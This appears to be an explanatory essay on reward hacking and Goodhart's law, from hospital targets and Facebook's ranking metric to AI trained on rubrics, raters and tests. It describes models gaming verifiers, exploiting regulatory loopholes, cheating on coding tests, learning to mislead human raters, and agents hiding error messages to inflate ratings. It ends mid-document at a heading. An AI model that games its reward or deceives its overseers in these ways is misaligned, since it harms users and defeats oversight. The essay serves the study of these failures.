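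Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. They assume that welfare rises with each of several attributes of the world, that resources are limited, and that the index rises with each attribute it counts but omits at least one. If optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

That isn't always bad. If the woman had started with half an hour each of exercise and study and 11 hours with friends, the same final week would have raised her welfare from 4.73 to 4.90. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two more conditions to show that optimization eventually pushes welfare below any given level. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

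The second condition fails in the example because hours with friends can't go below zero, so her welfare stops falling at 4.90. If complete isolation were catastrophic for her, there might be no such limit. The model also assumes that giving up some of one good always makes room for more of another. If losing her friends made the woman too miserable to study, even an assistant with this index would have a reason to leave her some time with them.

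### How rarely a proxy is safe

A developer might hope for an incomplete index that never causes this trouble. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if any change in a system's behaviour that raises the expected proxy score never lowers the expected true score.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is equally valuable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must clean each room either always or never. It becomes hackable if the robot can also clean a room some of the time. Cleaning only the attic one day in ten then earns a proxy score of 0.1, while cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0, although cleaning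 the kitchen every day is worth ten times as much.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable: those that rank all behaviour exactly as the true reward does, and useless ones that give everything the same score. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the system does each thing in each situation. If two such sums rank behaviour differently and neither is constant, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. The result still holds when only behaviour that is nearly optimal by the proxy is considered. If the system has a finite list of policies to choose from, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, but finding it requires knowing the true reward.

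This is a strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues admit. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only behaviour it undervalues is an excellent one that the system would never have found, so a hackable proxy may never be hacked. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and co-authors. This definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and such a proxy is hackable if optimizing it fully gives worse results than the reference policy. If the woman's reference week is 3, 3 and 6 hours, her index is hackable even under this looser definition.

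### What the replies presuppose

A developer could avoid this failure by stopping the optimization early, but someone has to know when to stop. In the example, the right point is when the index reaches 4.00. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a developer can stop in time if there is a known limit on how far the proxy is from the true reward. Stopping then may give up real benefits, since for most of the true rewards within that limit, continuing would have been better.

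*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that produce many answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. It shows that, under certain technical conditions, average true quality changes direction at most once as the number of answers grows. Quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Stopping early is a mistake if quality only rises, or if it falls before it rises. The paper's method finds the turning point from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. Applying it to a welfare index would require measuring true welfare in at least some cases, including the time with friends that the index left out.

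A developer could instead optimize weakly, by penalizing the system for departing from its ordinary behaviour. This assumes that small departures can't do much harm or earn much undeserved credit. Kwa and colleagues show that the second assumption fails when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. A system that adopts a plan with a faulty score of 10,000 once in 1,000 times raises its average score by about 10. Adopting a plan with a faulty score of a million once in 100,000 times raises the average just as much, and the system behaves normally even more often. With heavy enough tails, the penalty the system incurs can shrink towards zero without reducing the gain in its score, and people end up no better off than before.

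Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend revising the index as the system works, so that at each stage it counts the goods that matter most at the margin. When the woman spends 3, 3 and 6 hours, an extra hour of exercise or study is worth more to her than an extra hour with friends, so her index is the right one to start with. At 4 hours each, an extra hour of any of the three is worth the same, and the developer should stop the assistant or change the index. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an index chosen this way improves welfare over small enough steps, as long as the system doesn't waste resources. Someone must therefore watch all the goods, including those outside the index, and the system must change things slowly enough for people to react and must not interfere with the revisions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that its repair method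 produces rewards that aren't hackable in Laidlaw's looser sense, but that method also needs feedback from someone who can recognize a bad result.

Adding the missing good solves the example if all three goods have their proper weights, since the assistant then settles on 4 hours of each. If the developer counts friends at half their proper weight, the assistant settles on 5⅓ hours each of exercise and study and 1⅓ hours with friends. Her welfare is then 5.77, lower than before the assistant did anything. The assistant makes her worse off unless the weight on friends is at least about two-thirds of the correct one. And if the developer measures friendship by, for example, counting messages, the assistant can raise the index just by sending messages.

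Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider holding everything outside the index constant. This prevents the harm, but in the example it also prevents the benefit, because if the woman must keep her six hours with friends, 3 and 3 is already the best way to divide the rest. This approach also requires the system to protect things nobody has told it about.

### Measures of attitudes

This mathematics does not depend on the goal being objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state their theorem for a person's preferences, and the calculation about the 12 hours would be the same if the three activities were only things the woman wanted. A rating of her satisfaction can be high because she was in a good mood or because the app asked for five stars at the right moment. If the developer records only how pleased she is today, the assistant will sacrifice how she feels next year.

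Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that human ratings, ratings by AI judges and automatic checks of answers all compress something with many dimensions into a simpler score, so very different behaviour can earn the same reward. Unlike an index, a person's overall rating can reflect goods that no designer thought to list. But people can only rate what they notice, and the developer still has to train on the rating.

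Once someone measures an attitude-based target, the assistant can therefore raise Ana's rating without satisfying her, and it can still satisfy her by changing what she wants.

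## What happens when written standards are used as targets

Goodhart's law explains why a standard can fail once someone optimizes for it, but not how much people lose when it fails or whether they would have been better off without it. Two large institutions have tried optimizing a measure of people's welfare, and several recent experiments have trained AI systems on written standards.

### The four-hour target in English hospitals

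From 2004, England's public hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The required share fell to 95% in 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, while the average emergency patient brought in $140. Managers who kept missing the target could lose their jobs. The target was objective because patients' opinions of their wait did not affect the measurement.

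Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied how doctors responded to the four-hour NHS waiting time target. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, more than 10% of patients left in the last ten minutes before the deadline. Because there were no systematic records of waits from before 2004 and no exempt hospitals to compare with, Gruber and colleagues estimated what the pattern of waits would have looked like without this spike. They concluded that the target shortened waits by 21 minutes, or 8%, for the patients it affected.

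The target also distorted medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients. The extra patients used hardly any resources on the ward, which suggests that hospitals admitted them mainly to end their timed wait. Government payments for inpatient care rose by about 5% as a result.

Yet the target seems to have saved lives. Among affected patients, deaths within 30 days fell by 14% and deaths within a year by 3%. These figures rely on the assumption that staff didn't select healthier patients to hurry through, which the patients' recorded characteristics support. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimated that the target led to about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13, at a cost per year of healthy life that the health service routinely accepts for new treatments.

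The extra admissions, rather than the shorter waits, might have saved these lives. To test this, Gruber and colleagues compared days when the wards were more or less crowded. Crowding changed how many extra patients the hospitals admitted, but hardly changed the effect on deaths. The effect on deaths and the reduction in waiting both varied with how ill patients were. Shorter waits are therefore the more likely explanation, although VoxEU cautions that this part of the evidence isn't causal. An observational study of more than five million English patients also links longer waits to more deaths. It estimated one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours, according to Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*.

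Hospitals gamed the measure, but patients still benefited, probably because waiting harms people who are seriously ill. Doctors also cared about their patients for reasons unrelated to the target, which limited how far they would go to meet the deadline. An AI system scored only on meeting the deadline would not be limited in this way.

The cut-off is also flawed because a hospital gains nothing under the target by hurrying a patient who has already waited five hours. In *The four-hour A&E target is a sham*, Galloway accuses hospitals of gaming the figures while the sickest patients remain at risk, though this is a newspaper article by one doctor, not a study. A target also can't create staff or beds. By 2017 the health service as a whole hadn't met the target for two years, and supporters quoted by Medical Xpress (2017) blamed rising demand and full hospitals.

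### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts in people's feeds. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that the company would favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he was changing his product teams' goal from finding relevant content to helping people have such interactions (Fortune, 2018). *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* describes the result as a well-being metric, and quotes Zuckerberg as saying that Facebook's services should be good for people as well as fun.

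According to a second Fortune (2018) report, the changes reduced the time people spent on Facebook by roughly 5%, which suggests that holding people's attention was not the company's only aim.

Facebook's goal resembles friendship, which appears on most objective lists, but its score counted comments and emoji reactions. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that a reaction such as a heart or an angry face counted five times as much as a like. Suppose, leaving out comments, that one post gets 100 likes and 8 hearts, and another gets 30 angry faces. The first scores 140 and the second 150, so the post that angered 30 people scores higher than the one that pleased 108. Facebook was measuring an objective-sounding standard partly by the feelings that people expressed.

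Internal documents recorded some good effects. According to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, interactions began to increase. Facebook also found that people considered content more meaningful when close connections had shared it. This supports the aim of the change but doesn't show that people's lives improved.

The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained the documents, which also contained warnings. Facebook's researchers had found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reactions. The ranking also gave heavy weight to reshared posts, among which misinformation and violent content were unusually common. Some European parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform, according to a passage quoted in Warzel's *The Algorithm Tweaks Won't Save Us*. In this case,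 outsiders gamed the ranking system because it rewarded them with an audience.

According to the News Media Alliance's *The Facebook Files Reveal Direct Knowledge of Harmful Policies and Practices*, a Facebook spokesman replied that the company's ranking changes were not to blame for the world's divisions. The memos are good evidence that the metric rewarded angry content, but they don't measure how much worse off users were. Facebook eventually reduced the problem by giving the angry reaction a weight of zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, according to *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*.

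The hospital measure held up better than Facebook's because a shorter wait helps a patient even if the doctor only wants to avoid a fine. Facebook counts a comment written in anger as an interaction, although it doesn't bring two people closer.

### Rubrics in AI training

AI developers face a similar problem when they want a model to give good medical advice, which a computer can't check the way it checks a sum. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for a good answer. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explain that rubrics are attractive mainly because people can read which criteria an answer met, whereas a reward model gives a single number without reasons.

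In training, a *verifier*, usually another language model, marks each criterion as met or not. If $g_k$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

The verifier may mark an answer wrongly, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these two problems. The researchers trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong verifier. A panel of three more capable models then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and counted how many of these credits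 all three panel models rejected. They also asked the panel models to compare answers from before and after training without seeing any rubric.

| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality without a rubric, medicine (seven-point scale) | −2.26 | −0.95 |
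| Change in overall quality without a rubric, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

With the weak verifier, the training score kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. This verifier often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or was merely on the right subject. The strong verifier made these kinds of mistakes about one-seventh as often.

Better marking didn't solve the second problem. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 86% of questions, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78%. Training made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% for being correct or leaving things out. It is easier to list what a good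 answer should mention than to list all the ways an answer can mislead.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. When this likelihood stopped rising, the panel's score had usually stopped rising too. A developer could use this sign to decide when to stop training, but it would reveal only the verifier's mistakes. It can't detect faults that the rubric leaves out, because the panel's score leaves them out too.

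### Which repairs helped

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse (2026)* found an even larger gap and tested several explanations for it. It trained small models on rubrics for health questions, then scored them in two ways. The first was the usual rubric score. The second, called appropriateness, used criteria written by practising doctors and kept out of training, such as whether the answer clearly told someone to seek urgent care. Training raised the rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut the appropriateness score from 54.1 to 26.0.

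When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. One was that the answer shouldn't bury its advice to see a doctor.

The researchers blame the way the reward adds up criteria. In an invented example, a rubric has two equally weighted items: the right advice about urgency, which the model gives 20% of the time, and a reminder to drink fluids, which it gives 50% of the time. Its average reward is 0.35. Always mentioning fluids would raise this by 0.25, and so would getting the urgency right 70% of the time. Mentioning fluids is much easier, so training will favour it.

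If the model instead gets credit only when it meets both criteria, and it meets them independently, its average reward is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Always mentioning fluids would add 0.10, while getting the urgency right 70% of the time would add 0.25. Improving on the harder criterion now increases the reward more, even though the wording of both criteria is the same.

| Training | Rubric score | Appropriateness |
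|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Added up, with a lower limit on length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Added up, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, in groups that the answer must meet in full | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each naming a failure that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers and new weights made little difference, while every way of judging the criteria together helped. But even the best of these left appropriateness well below its starting point. Training the model to imitate sample answers from the same dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3, which suggests that much of the decline came from optimizing the reward. However, imitation also lowered the model's scores on a medical exam and a science exam.

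The problem also depends on the subject. Adding up criteria reduced appropriateness by 29 points in medicine and 11 in science, but raised it by 16 in writing. AI judges also sometimes disagree about which answer is better. When two judges compared science answers without a rubric, one preferred the original model 90% of the time and the other 1%. The medical results are more reliable because both judges preferred the original model. However, neither study had doctors grade the final answers.

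A developer can also test a rubric before training on it. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent wrote bad answers that met every criterion, and another revised the rubric to catch them, for up to seven rounds. The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77% of the time, compared with 70% for rubrics written in one go. Models trained on the revised rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method can only repair faults that the attacking agent finds and a third agent recognizes, so a stronger model in training might still find others.

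### Regulations with gaps in them

Laws and regulations are written standards too, and people have exploited their gaps for centuries. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a language model would do the same. They built simulations of 32 real sets of rules as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. The model read the rules and how its plan would be scored, then proposed a plan. A second model worked out the plan's consequences and scored it. Nobody told the first model to look for loopholes. Whenever a plan exploited one, the system added a rule against it and training continued.

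The model found 61% of the historical loopholes, and 91% of the strategies it found matched one of them. It may have read about some of these loopholes in its original training data, since they are public record. The contribution of reward training is also less clear than the paper's title suggests, because sampling the same number of plans from the model without that training found 54% of the historical loopholes. In 20 simulations set in fictional worlds, this simpler method found 61% of the planted loopholes, while the trained model found only 52%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models will find loopholes when they try to score well than that training makes them better at finding them.

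Adding rules didn't stop the model from finding loopholes. In five simulations that ran for 100 rounds instead of ten, the highest scores came early, but the model kept finding new exploits. Many of the added rules banned the visible features of the last exploit without closing the underlying loophole, so later plans used the same mechanism while sounding more compliant. Making penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first exploit but had little effect on how many the model found. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to review its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes.

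In these simulations, language models play the institutions. Liu and colleagues treat the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real damage. Real lawmakers might write better rules than the automatically generated ones, but they are slower, and a model can try thousands of plans before they meet.

### Software tests

Even software tests can be flawed standards, though they seem the most promising kind because a program either passes or fails and no one has to judge its quality. Developers have often compared their models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems with tests for each solution. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those audited (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro,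 another set of programming problems, also found many faulty tasks.

OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems in training. This makes faulty tests more misleading. A model that solves a problem in a new way may fail a test that accepts only one particular solution, while a model that has memorised that solution passes. Training a model on such tests would reward guessing what the test's author had in mind over solving the user's problem.

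Tests can also pass work that should fail. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate varied widely depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task, of which 50 succeed without cheating, 20 pass by cheating and 30 fail. Its success rate is 70% if the evaluator counts cheating as success, 50% if they count it as failure, and 62.5% if they exclude the attempts that involved cheating. The test results alone aren't enough to determine which figure is right, so someone has to decide what the task was meant to require and whether the model did it.

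### Whether more detailed standards fail less

A very crude standard can fail almost completely. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model to answer yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citations, legal terms and length. Its share of correct answers fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because its answers grew until they reached the length limit and were cut off before giving a clear yes or no. None of the medical rubrics did that much damage, but the studies used different models, tasks and measures, so the medical rubrics' greater detail may not be the reason.

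Adding criteria doesn't necessarily make a standard safer. An extra criterion helps if it penalizes a fault that the others miss, as in *Rubric Armor*. But if it rewards one more easy thing to mention, it gives the model another way to make up for missing what matters. Facebook improved its standard by removing a reward, and the medical models improved when researchers combined criteria without adding any. More detail can also reduce the number of failures while making the remaining ones harder to recognize, as extra rules did in the simulated regulations.

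### How soon anyone notices

Failures of written standards often leave evidence that others can check. Anyone with the hospital records can see the spike just before four hours, and a lawyer would quickly notice a model that never answers the question. These failures also don't change what the affected people want. A patient who spends six hours in a corridor still wants to see a doctor, whatever the hospital reports, but a user whose assistant has changed what she wants may have no complaint.

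But someone has to look beyond the score to notice such failures. The medical models appeared to improve when judged by the rubric, and a worried parent may not know that the advice to see a doctor should have come first. Facebook's researchers recognized problems with its metric, but the public did not see their memos until 2021. By contrast, OpenAI noticed within days that an update partly based on users' approval had made ChatGPT flatter people. How soon a failure is discovered depends on how sudden it is and who has access to the evidence, as well as on the kind of target.

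A small failure that lasts can do more harm than a large one that is found quickly. Suppose users of an assistant trained on a rubric lose two points of welfare a month, and the developer finds the fault after three months. They lose six points in total. If users of an assistant trained on approval lose half a point a month but nobody notices for two years, they lose twelve points in total.

None of these studies measures both the harm and the time it takes to discover it. A trial could do so by training four versions of one health assistant: one on users' approval, one on a short rubric, one on a long rubric, and one on the long rubric with its criteria grouped. Each would need the same amount of training. The researchers would save copies along the way, because a standard that works under light optimization may fail under more. They would then randomly assign people to the versions and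 follow them for months.

The main outcome should be one that no version was trained on, such as whether people with urgent symptoms reached a doctor in time. The researchers would also test whether people's wants had changed. To measure visibility, they would record when users, the developer's ordinary checks and outside doctors each first reported a problem. If the long rubric did less harm than the short one in every saved copy, that would be good evidence that detail protects people. If it did less harm only in the early copies, the extra detail would have delayed the failure without preventing it.

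## How human raters make an objective target manipulable again

Anyone with a cuff can measure Alice's blood pressure. But a health assistant mostly produces advice, and manipulation becomes possible again because a *rater* has to read the advice to decide whether it is good. The rater may be a person or a model standing in for one.

1. The target is that the assistant's advice improves Alice's health. Nobody's attitudes are part of it.
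2. Training needs a number for each piece of advice, usually long before anyone could observe its effect on her health.
3. A rater supplies the number by judging whether the advice meets the standard.
4. Training therefore rewards the assistant for the rater's judgement, which depends on what the rater believes.
5. So anything that improves the rater's opinion of the advice raises the reward, whether or not it helps Alice.

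The standard in step 1 is objective, but the reward in step 4 isn't, because it changes whenever the rater's opinion does.

The argument holds even if raters are usually right, as long as some of their mistakes are predictable. Random errors average out over many answers, so a system can't learn to exploit them. But if a rater reliably trusts answers that cite statistics, a system can learn to cite statistics to get better ratings.

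### From a standard to a score

HealthBench, a test of medical AI that OpenAI released in 2025, includes every step in this chain. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 medical conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The doctors wrote a rubric for each conversation. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports a total of 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, rather than a doctor, reads each answer and marks every criterion as met or not, and these marks determine the score.

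OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's marks against doctors' marks. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that agreement between GPT-4.1 and doctors ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between doctors. By a simpler count, doctors split on only 22.5% of the 29,511 cases that at least two of them had marked. But they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two doctors marking at random at that rate would still agree on about 65% of cases.

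Little of this disagreement comes from some doctors being stricter than others, since which doctor gave the mark explains only 2.4% of the variation in marks. Doctors disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation lacked information that someone could have supplied, but in only 13% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, the same rate as when nothing was uncertain. This suggests that raters guess at the missing information.

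Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how well such scores track medical quality. They took answers from OpenAI's o3 model and had another model insert one serious error into each, such as a wrong dose, changing nothing else. Clinicians reviewed 117 pairs of original and corrupted answers, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the two answers most often got the same score. With ties counted as half, HealthBench scored the original higher in 60% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Wrong doses were among the errors it detected least often, although the clinicians were unanimous that they mattered.

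Ties were still the most common result when Farrow and colleagues tried two other models as judges. They conclude that the main problem is coverage, because a judge can't deduct points for a wrong dose if no criterion mentions the dose. The weakness is therefore mostly in turning the standard into a rubric. Studying the step from answer to judge requires a different kind of experiment.

### Answers that convince without being right

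In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with small models that are now old. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote a program. Both tasks have an objective standard, since the answer or program is either correct or incorrect.

Wen and colleagues trained the models on stand-ins for human approval. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on general user preferences and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because they had found that people check programs with a few simple tests. They then asked people to judge 250 answers from before and after training, allowing three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program.

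| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models more accurate, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. In the second row, people did worse than chance after training. The programmers were still trying, since they spent slightly longer on each program than before and wrote slightly more tests.

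Neither model had been asked to mislead anyone, but the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code too tangled for people to follow, so they relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the misleading behaviour came from the reward rather than from training itself. The experiment doesn't show how well raters would have done with more time, which matters because the correct answers to the reading questions came from people with no time limit.

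### Raters who see only part of what happened

More time doesn't help a rater judge something she never sees. Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their main example, an AI agent installs software and a person rates it from a log. The agent can use a command that hides error messages. If a program doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error.

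Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time. To use invented numbers, a success is worth 10, a failure −5, and a hidden failure −7, since nobody knows to fix it. Skipping is worth 0. When the rater sees an empty log, she believes it hides a failure with probability $p$.

| What the agent does | True average value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
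| Tries and hides errors | 1.5 | $5 - 3.5p$ |
| Skips the program | 0 | $-7p$ |

Hiding errors looks best whenever $p$ is below about 71%. A rater has to be very suspicious of silence before honesty pays.

Lang and colleagues prove that something like this always happens when training on appearances leads to the wrong behaviour. Write $J$ for the average true value of what a system does and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average value as it looks to the rater. Let $\bar E^+$ be the average amount by which she overestimates it, and $\bar E^-$ the average amount by which she underestimates it. Then

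$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-.$$

A system that looks best but isn't has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than one that is best but doesn't look it, so the left side is larger for the first system. That system must therefore either cause more overestimation, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, or reduce underestimation while lowering $J$, which they call *overjustification*. A health assistant would be overjustifying if it sent Alice for a pointless scan to make her file look thorough. The proof assumes that what happens fully determines what the rater sees.

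A developer who knew exactly what the rater could see, and what she would infer from it, could correct for this. Doing so produced the best behaviour in three of four small simulations. But it can't always work. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the developer can't learn from her ratings how much she would object to the hiding.

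### Model judges

Developers increasingly use models as judges because people are slow and expensive. Models don't get tired, and they may be more consistent than people. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which a panel of models agreed with clinicians slightly more than clinicians agreed with one another. The two authors think this probably reflects consistency, not better judgement. Consistency can be a drawback in training, because a mistake the judge makes every time is easier for another model to learn than one it makes occasionally.

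Model judges also learn from people and from other models. Wang and colleagues argue, in a survey rather than from a single experiment, that training on a model's judgements passes on its blind spots and its preferences for certain kinds of language, so that the trained model learns to cater to them. Recent work on HealthBench is more mixed on how easily style sways a judge. Farrow and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which scores changed a lot when researchers negated a sentence but much less when they added irrelevant material, as they should if the judge has specific criteria. Training a model against the judge is a much harder test, and in the medical rubric experiments it led weak verifiers to credit many answers that didn't deserve it.

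The score also depends on which model does the judging. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test for Chinese medical models, compared GPT-5.1 with a judge that its developers had adjusted to match physicians. GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for all 11 models. Shan and Shao point out that even the wording and layout of a rubric can change the scores a model gives.

More specific criteria make the choice of judge matter less. When Farrow and colleagues scored correct and false medical answers with a single general rubric, the results varied widely between judges. They varied less when the rubric listed particular facts to check. On the hardest cases, removing the fact-checking criteria raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%. A judge with a list of facts needs less medical knowledge and is less likely to be swayed by how an answer sounds.

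### Using raters who don't benefit

The simplest remedy is to ask someone other than Alice. Her attitudes then no longer affect the score, so the assistant gains nothing by soothing or flattering her.

The assistant can still mislead a rater who has no personal stake in its answers. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had no such stake, and on the reading task they earned up to twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one, but training the model still led them to misjudge its answers. If the rater learns how Alice is doing by asking her, the assistant can also gain by influencing what she says.

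The rater also usually reads the same text that Alice will read. A model that has learned to convince raters of false claims is therefore likely to convince her too, even though its developers never trained it on her approval.

### Measuring outcomes

Developers can also measure what happened instead of asking for an opinion. This removes the judge entirely, which is why training on true correctness worked so much better for Wen and colleagues.

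But a measurement has to cover enough. Their programming reward was already automatic, so no argument could sway it, but it failed because it used only two tests when the full set averaged 34. Measurements also suit some goods better than others. Wang and colleagues warn that rewards based on automatic checks are narrow, since a system can guess the right final answer and invent the reasoning. The outcomes that matter most to Alice, such as whether she has a stroke in ten years, come too late to use in training.

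### Judging with hindsight

If real outcomes take too long, a developer can simulate them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe that someone who rates advice immediately is predicting how it will turn out, and that the adviser can influence the prediction. A shopping assistant that falsely claims a television has 8K resolution gets a good rating before the customer takes the television home.

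In their method, a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A second model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the feature the customer wanted, and the customer rates the chatbot only after learning this. The simulation may contain mistakes, but the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating as long as its claims can't affect the simulated facts. Its claims can and should still affect what the customer buys.

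Liang and colleagues tested the result on 200 people, who shopped with one of two chatbots for products with hidden features. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the required feature. If it had the feature, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
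| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots equally well at first, even though those who used the first one ended up, on average, worse off than if they had bought nothing. A developer who looked only at immediate satisfaction would have seen no reason to prefer the second.

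Rating in hindsight guards against an assistant that misleads the rater about the consequences of its advice, but not against one that changes the rater's goals. Liang and colleagues told people which feature they needed, so the chatbot had no chance to change what they wanted. Outside the experiment, an assistant could persuade a customer that resolution doesn't matter, and she would then be satisfied in hindsight too. The final-reward rule that Carroll and colleagues examined has the same weakness. A short simulation also leaves out slow effects, and Liang and colleagues accept that long chains of events will need something more elaborate.

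### Debate and help with judging

A rater could also have help. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers in front of her, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Khan and co-authors concluded in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models lead to more truthful answers. Other methods break a task into parts, generate tests for a program, or have a model criticize the answer. All of these help keep the rater's beliefs about an output accurate. But Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that researchers had seldom tested such methods on subtle, misleading errors like those Wen's models had learned to produce.

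Debate should work best when one side can point to evidence that the rater can check. It offers less protection if neither debater mentions a fact that would hurt both their cases, or if the rater can't see the evidence, as with the hidden error message.

Farrow and colleagues tried a simpler kind of help, in which a model split each answer into claims and searched for evidence on each. They tested it on 380 pairs in which the rubric had given the corrupted answer the same score as the original. The model selected the inserted error for checking in 89% of cases and found it unsupported in 88% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors that the rubric had missed. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been right. If many were wrong, a model trained against this checker might learn to leave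 out true statements that are hard to look up.

### Deceiving a rater and changing her values

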